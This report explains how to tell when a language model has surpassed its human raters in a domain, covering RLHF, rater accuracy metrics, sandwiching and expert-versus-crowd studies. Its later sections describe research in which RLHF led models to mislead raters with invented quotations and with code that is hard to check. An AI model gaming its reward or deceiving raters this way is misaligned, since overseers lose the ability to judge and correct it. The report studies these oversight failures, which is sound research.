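# Detecting when a model surpasses its raters in a specific domain

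## What it means for a model to surpass its raters

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that a developer first trains to continue text and then trains further to give useful answers. This further training depends partly on raters, the people the developer pays or asks to judge the model's answers. Some raters are experts with professional training in the subject they judge, but crowdworkers and ordinary users usually have none. The process works as long as raters can tell better answers from worse ones. As models improve, raters may no longer be able to do this for medical advice but still be able to do it for, say, the tone of an email, so whether a model has surpassed its raters must be determined separately for each domain.

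### From a rating to a trained model

The standard way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its modern form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out to train systems on tasks that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip after people spent about an hour watching pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picking the better clip in each pair.

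Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to language models at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats their recipe as the canonical one. It goes like this:

1. The developer takes a model that can already follow instructions, gives it a prompt and samples several answers. Ouyang and colleagues showed their raters between four and nine at a time.
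2. A rater ranks the answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so one sitting yields a lot of data.
3. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those comparisons. It assigns each answer a single score.
4. The first model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it began.

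The scores in step 3 have a definite meaning. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, it predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two items with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being ranked above the other. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored item about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the rankings as well as possible.

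The reward model's training data record which answer a rater preferred, not which answer was true. About 40 contractors supplied the ratings for the OpenAI work, and any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. With that much data, occasional random errors are not a major concern. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. But if most raters make the same mistake, the reward model learns it like any other preference, and step 4 then trains the model towards it.

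Lambert describes RLHF, which relies on human ratings, as now only one of several components of training. Another is a newer method that rewards a model for answers a program can check, as in much of mathematics. The quality of raters matters most where a program can't check the answer.

The same kind of rating is also used to test the model. Ouyang and colleagues mainly measured how often raters preferred one model's answers to another's on prompts kept out of training. New raters who had supplied no training data preferred the trained models at about the same rate as the original raters. This rules out a model fitted only to the quirks of the original 40 raters, but both groups could still miss the same error, in which case training would reward it and the test would not detect it.

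### Three points that "surpass" runs together

When someone says that a model has surpassed its raters, they could mean any of these:

- The *performance crossover* is the point at which the model does the task better than its raters could do it themselves.
- The *judging crossover* is the point at which the model judges answers in the domain more accurately than its raters do.
- The *harm threshold* is the point beyond which training on the raters' feedback gives a worse model than leaving that feedback out.

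A diner who cannot cook can still taste that a chef's sauce has too much salt, and a chef who listens will make a better sauce next time. RLHF began in the same position. The people who chose between clips of the robot could not have steered it through a backflip themselves, so the performance crossover had already happened before training started, and this did no harm.

Raters may be unable to detect harmful errors in a medical answer, though, and then their approval is no evidence that the answer is safe. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which four physicians graded GPT-3's answers to real patients' questions. The researchers then showed a selection of these answers, alongside answers from doctors, to 96 members of the public. The public called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy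 ones, and 81% of the doctors' answers. People approved bad medical answers almost as readily as good ones. GPT-3 is obsolete, so the study is no guide to how often current models err.

A model can also surpass its raters at different skills in an unexpected order. It can be much better than they are at solving mathematics problems and still be worse at spotting a bad argument. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested 195 people and nine AI models on solving mathematics problems and on grading solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. People solved 80.8% of the problems and graded 74.5% of the flawed solutions correctly. Every model solved at least 94.7% of the problems, but their grading accuracy varied widely. OpenAI's GPT 5 graded 51.6% of the flawed solutions correctly, while the best grader among the models, Anthropic's Claude Fable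 5, reached 83.4%. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because their set included harder problems than the people saw.

The harm threshold differs from the others because it concerns how training on the ratings changes the model. Raters who are less accurate than the model may still improve it if their errors are scattered, while more accurate raters may make it worse if their errors all go in the same direction.

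### Why the points fall at different times

In domains where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, raters should stay useful long after the model has overtaken them at the task. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) illustrates the extremes with hash functions, which turn any text into a short code. Working out the code may be no harder than checking it, but finding a text that yields a given code can be very hard, while checking a proposed text takes a single run of the function. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that it is easier to pick a name from a list than to remember it, and that readers can recognise great prose they could never write.

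Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has many correct answers, producing one gets easier because any of them will do, while checking requires knowing exactly which answers are acceptable. This probably applies to much professional advice. For example, there are many sound ways to manage a bad back, and the hard part is distinguishing them from suggestions that are merely plausible.

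The kind of mistake a domain produces also matters. A patient may catch a false statement because something else contradicts it. But *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) observes that when an answer describes a drug's benefits and leaves out a dangerous interaction, nothing in the answer shows that anything is missing. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports that crowdworkers label simple images well, but that non-specialists cannot reliably judge health advice or the analysis of a geopolitical crisis.

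A model and its raters can be about equally accurate overall but err on different items. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with models as judges in six domains that bear on AI safety. Committees of three raters were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%, but only the raters were right on 12.7% of items and only the model on 15.5%. People corrected the model relatively often on items about deceptive AI behaviour, and the model had a large lead on items about bias and fairness. The similar overall scores are weak evidence about AI in general, because the researchers kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%.

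The crossover also depends on who the raters are and how a study scores them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers with web access check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of the same raters 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. A checker that scored 78% would have passed the judging crossover if compared with individual raters, but not if compared with the majority vote. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote still beat it, 71.3% to 60.5%, so "fact-checking" is evidently too broad a domain to have a single crossover.

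Raters' time and tools also matter. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that people approved more wrong answers after RLHF, but these people had three minutes for questions whose reference answers came from readers with no time limit. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which more time would not have helped. Raters were training a robotic hand to grasp an object but saw it only in flat images, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight instead of towards the object. The raters needed a second camera angle. Extra information does not always improve accuracy, though. When Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers from a model, accuracy was more than 30 points higher on a set of questions about bias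 but 26 points lower on a set of factual ones.

Raters' standards also change over the years. On Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models' answers, verdicts on fixed pairs of answers have grown steadily harsher, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). So a claim that a model has surpassed its raters means little unless it specifies who the raters were, when they judged the answers, how much time they had and what they could look up.

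### Measuring a rater

*Ground truth* is what is in fact correct. Researchers seldom have direct access to it, so they use an *answer key*, a set of recorded reference answers, and keys contain errors. In the GPT-3 study, the key was based on physicians' grades. Physicians who knew which answers came from the AI marked those as less accurate than the doctors' answers, while physicians who did not know found no significant difference. The grades that defined "low accuracy" came from physicians who knew, so some of those answers may have been better than their grades indicated.

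This invented example illustrates the other measures. Raters A and B each accept or reject the same 100 answers from a model, and the rows show the ground truth.

| | Both accept | Only A accepts | Only B accepts | Both reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| All answers | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 100 |

*Rater accuracy* is the share of answers that a rater judges correctly. A accepts 68 of the 80 correct answers and rejects 8 of the 20 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 76%. A rater who accepted every answer unread would score 80%. The *false approval rate*, the share of wrong answers that a rater accepts, is more informative. A accepts 12 of the 20 wrong answers, or 60%.

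*Kappa* measures agreement between raters beyond what chance would produce. A and B agree on 84 answers. Each accepts 80% of answers, so if they voted at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten of the agreements are wrong answers that both raters accepted. These count toward kappa like any other agreement, so raters who share a misconception can have a high kappa.

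Now suppose the answer key is wrong about five of the correct answers that A accepted, and marks them as errors. A's measured accuracy falls to 71%, and A's measured false approval rate rises to 17 of 25, or 68%. The model's score drops from 80% to 75%, although neither A nor the model has got worse.

A better model distorts the figures in the other direction. If it gives 95 correct answers out of 100 instead of 80, and A still accepts 85% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, A's accuracy rises to about 83% with no gain in skill. *Inverse scaling* of rater accuracy means that raters judge less accurately as the models they judge become more capable. For a rater like A, it would appear only if a loss of skill lowered accuracy by more than the model's improvement raised it, which suggests watching the false approval rate as well.

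### Signals of a crossover

Three observations would suggest that a model is surpassing its raters in a domain. The first is that non-experts' ratings drift away from experts' ratings of the same outputs. The second is that raters become less accurate as models improve. The third is that independent adjudicators increasingly side with the model when it disagrees with the raters or the answer key.

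These signals can all have more mundane causes. Experts may want different things from an answer than the public does, newer models may be getting harder questions, and an adjudicator who overturns a bad answer key has not shown that the raters were wrong. The evidence therefore has to establish in which domains the signals appear, whether they appear together there, and whether anyone can estimate rater accuracy without a trustworthy key. Developers also need to know how bad ratings must get before they would do better without them, and what should replace them.

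## Comparing non-expert ratings with expert ratings

Non-experts may approve of an answer because it is good or because they can't see what is wrong with it. Having experts rate the same outputs is one way to tell which. Neither group should know which outputs came from a model, because knowing can change their ratings, as it seems to have done for the physicians who graded GPT-3.

The researcher then measures agreement among the non-experts, among the experts, and between the two groups. Agreement among the experts is the baseline for judging the other results. A non-expert who reaches a kappa of 0.35 with an expert is doing about as well as anyone could expect if two experts reach only 0.4 with each other, but poorly if the experts reach 0.8. Repeating the measurements with newer models shows whether the two groups' ratings are diverging, provided that the raters and prompts stay comparable.

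### Sandwiching

Comparing non-expert ratings with expert ratings is most useful while experts are still better than the model. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to do this called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, using any method that doesn't involve help from experts, including written help. At the end, experts grade the result. The non-experts are in the same position everyone would be in with a model that knew more than any human, except that the experts can tell them afterwards whether they were fooled.

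*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version run at Anthropic. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help, then answered a fresh set without it. One group worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other worked on QuALITY, which asks about stories of some 5,000 words, and had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

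| Share of questions answered correctly | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted majority vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with an unreliable model did better than the people or the model alone, but they also became overconfident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. On the 84 questions where their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, they were right 81% of the time.

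The trial was small, with five people per task and 100 questions per condition. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one person from each group because they scored higher unaided (84% and 89%) than the model, and sandwiching requires participants who perform worse than the model. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which people supervising a truly superior model could not. No experts took part. The expert score for MMLU is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do, and the one for QuALITY comes from readers with no time limit.

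Later results, including those of Wen and colleagues on QuALITY questions and of Shi and colleagues, were less encouraging. Models have also passed 90% on MMLU since then, so the benchmark no longer meets sandwiching's requirement that experts outperform the model. Researchers who want to use the method now need harder tasks or better experts, and will presumably run out of both in some domains.

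### A gap that nearly closed

Creative writing is the clearest example of experts and non-experts disagreeing about the same outputs. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American writing programmes to imitate the style of 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same instructions and sample passages. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI one, without being told which was which, and chose the one that was better written or closer to the author's style. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the non-experts were 516 college-educated members of the public. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

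In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

| | Prompted: odds ratio | AI chosen | Kappa | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | AI chosen | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
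| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the AI's passage, and one below 1 that they favoured the human's. These ratios look more dramatic than they are. They divide the odds of choosing the AI's passage by the odds of choosing the human's, and because every reader had to pick one of the two, the second figure is just the first turned upside down. If readers choose the AI's passage with probability p, the odds ratio is

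(p / (1 − p))².

So an odds ratio of 8.16 means that the AI won 74% of the time, or a little under three wins for every loss, rather than eight. The "AI chosen" columns all use this formula.

With prompting alone, general readers clearly leaned towards the AI on quality, while trained writers leaned against it. The trained writers agreed with one another moderately well, but the general readers agreed barely more than chance. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would still probably learn their collective preference for the AI.

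Some independent evidence suggests that the writers were reacting to something real in the text. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more machine-like Pangram rated a passage, the less the writers liked it, but general readers did not mark such passages down. Clichés and similar measurable habits explained only about a sixth of the link between detection and the writers' dislike.

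A second analysis, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), compared the 28 writers with 131 general readers, using majority votes instead of individual choices. On writing quality, with prompting, the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs and the general readers in 44.0%, a gap of 38.7 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the gap was 6.7 points. The gap on style fell from 19.3 points to about zero.

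The matching design and kappas suggest that both papers use the same judgments from the same 28 writers, so this is not an independent replication. The remaining 6.7 points were not statistically significant with 131 general readers, but the difference after fine-tuning was significant in the larger study, with 516, so the gap had not disappeared, though it had narrowed a lot. The change of material could also explain some of the narrowing, because the prompted passages came from three models and imitated all 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from one model and imitated 30.

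### Error or taste

Non-expert ratings can differ from expert ratings because of error or taste. A rater makes an *error* when the judgment conflicts with ground truth, as when a patient approves a dangerous dose. Raters differ in *taste* when they want different things from an output and each gets what they want, as when one reader prefers the smoother of two passages. Both can produce the same gap in the data, but they call for different responses. A developer whose customers are ordinary readers may be right to train on those readers' tastes, but training on their errors doesn't help anyone.

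The reasons readers gave for their choices help somewhat in comparing non-expert and expert ratings. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, general readers praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow, while the writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and what the characters were thinking. One general reader complained of the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for long sentences. That complaint is fair if the question is which passage is nicer to read, but it would probably lead the reader to the wrong answer if the question is which passage sounds more like Wallace.

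Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that differences in taste explain much of the conflict between studies of AI fiction. For each of 101 readers from five earlier datasets, they trained a small model to predict the reader's preferences from 17 measurable features of the text. Grouping readers by which features mattered most produced two clusters. One, mostly lay readers, put weight on readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. The other, mostly critics and writers, cared more about variety of theme, rhythm and shifts of emotion. The grouping did not use the readers' credentials, which makes the split more convincing. But the lay readers and the critics came from different datasets and had read different stories, which may explain part of the split.

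Taste matters less when raters judge factual answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested the quality of users' votes on the site of the same name, now called Arena. It sampled 160 contests between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo, and had two experts vote again without seeing the model names. The experts checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each contest. Users agreed with the experts 72.8% to 83.1% of the time. The experts agreed with each other on 89.8% of the contests against Llama-2-13B and 79.4% of those against GPT-3.5-Turbo.

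Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no single right answer, which this report calls taste. They attribute most of the extra disagreement between users and experts to users missing factual errors, which this report calls error. This division is sensible, but the comparison supports only limited conclusions. The experts were graduate students at Berkeley, so they probably differed from the users as much in care as in expertise.

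The percentages are also raw agreement, with no correction for chance, and GPT-4-Turbo won most of its contests with both users and experts. Against Llama-2-13B, users gave it 81.2% of the wins and the first expert gave it 89.4%. Two people voting at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time, and users agreed with that expert 72.8% of the time. This calculation is rough because it ignores ties, which the site allows. Still, the check mainly established that users and experts both preferred the better model overall, and it is weak evidence that users could judge an individual contest.

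Emotional support is harder to judge objectively than factual accuracy but easier than fiction. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) compared how three experts, a pool of crowdworkers and three language models rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. The raters scored 21 aspects of the replies, such as whether the helper validated the other person's emotions. The study measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences between ratings more than small ones.

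The median kappa between two experts was 0.58. The crowdworkers reached 0.33 with the experts' median rating, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.60. The median of three experts' ratings is less noisy and easier to agree with than one expert's ratings, so Gemini's figure doesn't mean that it beat an individual expert. But the crowdworkers were compared with the same median and still did much worse. If the experts' ratings are taken as correct, Gemini had passed the judging crossover relative to these crowdworkers.

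Some of the crowdworkers' ratings look like errors. The crowdworkers scored the replies higher than the experts did on 18 of the 21 aspects. When one helper replied that everyone wishes things were different, the experts marked this as dismissive. One crowdworker agreed, but another took it as validating the person's emotions, a third as encouraging them to say more, and a fourth as showing understanding. Even after an hour of training, one group of crowdworkers did not reach the experts' level of agreement on whether a reply explored the other person's feelings.

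For one set of conversations, however, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support, and crowdworkers matched these better than experts did on six of the nine aspects, with median kappas of 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. The support-seekers' ratings are about as close to ground truth as a study can get, because the questions were about how understood or cared for a reply would make them feel. The researchers suspect that support-seekers and crowdworkers both rate generously to be nice. That alone could produce the match, because a weighted kappa goes up when two groups use the same part of the scale. But the experts may also have been applying a professional standard of empathy that the support-seekers did not share.

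### When experts disagree

These comparisons treat "the experts" as a single standard. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* with three certified psychiatrists. Each rated 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages on eight factors, using five-point scales. The responses came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and the psychiatrists did not know which model wrote each one. They had a detailed rubric and attended a 90-minute session beforehand to learn to apply it consistently.

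The study reports agreement as an *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), which suits ratings on a scale. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses themselves:

ICC = variance between responses / (variance between responses + variance between raters + leftover variance).

An ICC of 1 means that all raters give each response the same score. An ICC near 0 means that scores depend almost entirely on the rater and on noise. By a common guideline, ICCs below 0.40 are poor and those of 0.75 or higher are excellent. The psychiatrists' ICCs ranged from 0.087, for how well a response made an AI's limits clear, to 0.295, for active listening.

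A low ICC can also arise when the responses are all about equally good, since raters then have little real difference to detect. That may have contributed here, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the psychiatrists differed in a consistent direction. Of the 170 responses that Rater A scored 4 for making the AI's limits clear, Rater C scored 163 as 2. In interviews, Rater C explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help.

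Averaging more raters makes the score more stable. If one rater has reliability ICC, the average of k similar raters has reliability

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC).

With three psychiatrists, the reliability of the average rating is 0.223 to 0.556. Reaching 0.75 would take eight psychiatrists for active listening and 32 for the AI's limits. The average from 32 would be reliable, but it would combine several clinical philosophies, and quite possibly none of the 32 would defend the resulting score. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such conflicts are irreducible, which seems too strong for the dispute between A and C. A developer could decide whether an explicit reminder is required and put that in the rubric, and the psychiatrists could then probably agree on which responses contain one. Collecting more ratings would not settle whether to require the reminder, because that is a policy decision.

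The experts also disagreed most about responses where mistakes could do serious harm. Their ratings of responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts lay on average 0.60 points from their mean, compared with 0.46 for responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, though this difference is modest.

### What the gap can and cannot establish

A widening gap between non-expert and expert ratings suggests that non-experts are increasingly missing something, but only if both groups judged the same outputs, the experts agree with each other, and the dispute is about facts. Rankings from late 2025 show how easily the first condition fails. That November, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena launched Arena Expert, a separate ranking based on the most expert-level prompts from real users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* reports that by 1 December, Claude Opus 4.5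 and Grok 4.1 had almost the same score on general prompts (1460 and 1465), but scored 1545 and 1440 on expert prompts. A 105-point lead on this scale means winning about 65% of contests.

LMArena attributes the difference to expert users' higher standards. This may be right, and Gostev (2026), in *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk that draws on Arena's data, still lists satisfying expert users among the things that models do badly. But the two rankings also use different prompts, and harder prompts may expose weaknesses that any voter would notice. To separate the two explanations, Arena would have to ask ordinary users to judge the same answers as the experts.

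A widening gap between non-expert and expert ratings also doesn't show that the model has surpassed anyone. In the creative-writing study, trained writers judged the prompted models' work to be worse than that of trained writers, but general readers preferred the models' work. Non-experts can become unable to judge quality well before the model is any good. Locating the judging crossover also requires the model's own ratings, which the empathy study collected.

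A closing gap is evidence that the outputs have improved by the experts' standards, but not that non-experts have become better judges. In the creative-writing study, the gap on quality closed mainly because the experts moved 44.9 points towards the AI, while the general readers moved 12.9 points and still hardly agreed with one another. Similar averages can hide a lot of disagreement. After fine-tuning, the experts preferred the AI's passage in 62.2% of pairs and the general readers in 68.9%, but if their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would agree on only about 55% of pairs. A gap can also close because the experts can no longer see the faults either. In interviews after the study, several of the writers said they had lost confidence in their ability to tell good human writing from AI writing.

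*Low agreement among experts* means that the size of the gap between expert and non-expert ratings depends on which expert the researcher hired. Non-experts may still be worse than experts, and three psychiatrists are too few to show much about psychiatrists in general. But low agreement does show that the question needs revising before anyone uses the answers as a standard. In the empathy study, a typical pair of experts had a kappa of 0.77 on whether a reply gave practical advice, which a reader can point to in the text, but only 0.29 on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the other person's experiences. Answers to the second, vaguer question would be an unreliable standard even if they came from well-qualified raters.

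## How rater accuracy changes as models improve

When questions have known answers, a researcher can score raters against those answers instead of comparing them with experts. The researcher keeps the raters, their time limit, their tools and the questions the same, changes only the model whose answers they judge, and plots rater accuracy against the model's capability. As in comparisons with experts, raters should judge blind. They should also see each question only once, because they may judge it better the second time.

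If raters' accuracy falls as the models improve, they are probably struggling to judge the better models' answers. But rising accuracy doesn't show that they can judge those answers well, since accuracy can rise without any gain in skill, as it did for rater A earlier.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose that a share c of the model's outputs are correct, that raters approve a share a of the correct ones, and that f is their false approval rate. Then

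rater accuracy = c·a + (1 − c)(1 − f).

The first term covers correct outputs that raters approve, and the second covers wrong outputs that they reject. As a model improves, c rises, so accuracy depends more on a and less on f. Here is an invented example:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs (c) | 50% | 90% |
| Correct outputs approved (a) | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs approved (f) | 30% | 70% |
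| Rater accuracy | 80% | 84% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Approved outputs that are wrong | 25% | 8% |

Rater accuracy rises by four points, even though raters now catch 30% of errors instead of 70%. They would score 81% on the newer model even if they approved every wrong output. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of correct outputs that raters approve (a) and the share of wrong outputs that they reject (1 − f), so correct and wrong outputs count equally however many there are of each. It falls to 60%, ten points above what guessing would give.

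The last row shows that fewer of the approved outputs are wrong with the newer model, which is good for users, but this improvement comes mostly from the model rather than the raters. Discarding the outputs that raters rejected cut the share of wrong outputs from 50% to 25% with the older model, but only from 10% to 8% with the newer one, so a developer is paying for ratings that add very little.

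Measuring f also requires more outputs as models improve, because the estimate depends on wrong outputs and better models produce fewer of them. Estimating f to within ten percentage points takes about 100 wrong outputs. A researcher would need about 200 outputs from the older model to get that many, and about 1,000 from the newer one. Deliberately adding wrong outputs reduces the number that raters must review, but raters who notice that half of what they see is wrong may become more suspicious than they would be in their normal work.

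### Harder errors and more convincing errors

False approval can rise because the errors that remain are harder to see. A model that no longer makes arithmetic slips may still overlook a special case. False approval can also rise because training has made errors more convincing, for example by rewarding a confident tone or many citations. Errors that are harder to see are a by-product of progress and should appear under almost any training method. More convincing errors may come from training on the ratings, in which case a developer could address them.

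In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a model acting as a judge can miss far more errors when the solutions come from a stronger model. Fifteen models solved problems and graded one another's solutions. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers measured error detection on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

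The weaker models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier to detect. Stronger models tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. For strong models' solutions, filtering by GPT-4o, the better judge, improved results only slightly more than filtering by a model with 7 billion parameters.

Problem difficulty, by contrast, mainly changed a, the approval of correct solutions, and had no consistent effect on the detection of wrong ones. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so on hard problems they rejected correct solutions that differed from their own wrong answers. If people do the same, a researcher who gives newer models harder questions could see rater accuracy fall even if raters were no easier to fool. However, Zhou and colleagues did not test people, and their stronger models also had different training, so some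 of the errors may have been more convincing as well as harder to detect.

Researchers can isolate the second explanation by changing a model's manner without changing its ability. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used instructions to make outputs more or less assertive, then compared the errors crowdworkers reported with those the researchers found. The more assertive an output was, the fewer of its factual errors the crowdworkers caught. More complex writing had a similar but weaker effect. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

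False approval can also rise because a model stops declining to answer. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models, from early GPT-3 versions to GPT-4, on tasks including addition, anagrams and science questions. Early models often avoided questions, whereas larger models with more training in following instructions more often gave plausible wrong answers, and people often overlooked the errors on difficult questions. Raters don't mistake refusals for correct answers, so if a researcher counts refusals as wrong outputs, replacing them with real attempts raises f even if the errors are no subtler.

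### An experiment on people

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors more convincing to people. People judged the outputs of two small models, Llama-2-7B on reading questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B on programming, before and after RLHF.

The reading questions came from QuALITY, with the options cut down to the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an option and argued for it. Raters could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which option was right. The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of the official tests (34 on average). Raters had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

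The 35 reading raters were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The ten programming raters were students of computer science or electronic engineering. The researchers had first hired larger groups for both tasks and dropped people who did badly or carelessly in a trial round, so the remaining raters were better than a typical crowd. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

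There were three training setups, each with a different reward:

- The *task-specific* reward came from a reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions.
- The *general* reward came from a reward model trained on users' votes on Arena.
- The *programming* reward went to any program that passed the two easiest official tests. In a pilot study, raters had written only 2.4 simple tests per program, so this was a fair imitation of them. It correlated with raters' verdicts almost as well (0.59) as raters' verdicts did with one another (0.63).

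Raters judged both versions' outputs for 250 questions in each dataset, without knowing which version had produced which output.

| | Change in approval | Rater error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
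| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in every setup, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. Wen and colleagues calculated false approval only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in false approval can't have come from the trained model solving the easy questions and leaving raters with the hard ones.

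An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from chance. If half of the model's answers are correct, the accuracy formula simplifies to 0.5 + (a − f)/2, so an accuracy of 41.5% means that raters approved wrong answers 17 percentage points more often than right ones. Ratings like these could make a model worse. However, some of the errors were probably hesitation, because the researchers counted "unsure" answers as rejections.

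Carelessness is unlikely to explain the higher error rates. Reading raters used their full three minutes with both versions, and programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setup, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

The outputs suggest that RLHF made errors harder for raters to spot. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but before RLHF the evidence was sometimes nonsense, and the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics looked relevant. The programs written after RLHF were harder to read and had fewer separate functions, so raters had to rely on their own tests. One of these programs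 passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The pre-RLHF program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clear layout made the fault easy to find.

As a check, the researchers also trained models on true correctness instead of imitated approval. Correctness improved, and false approval rose much less. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

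### Faults in the training code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious faults. During training on the reading task, the code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of questions could no longer be answered. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could not check whether answers were correct. Training could therefore improve little besides how convincing the model's arguments sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

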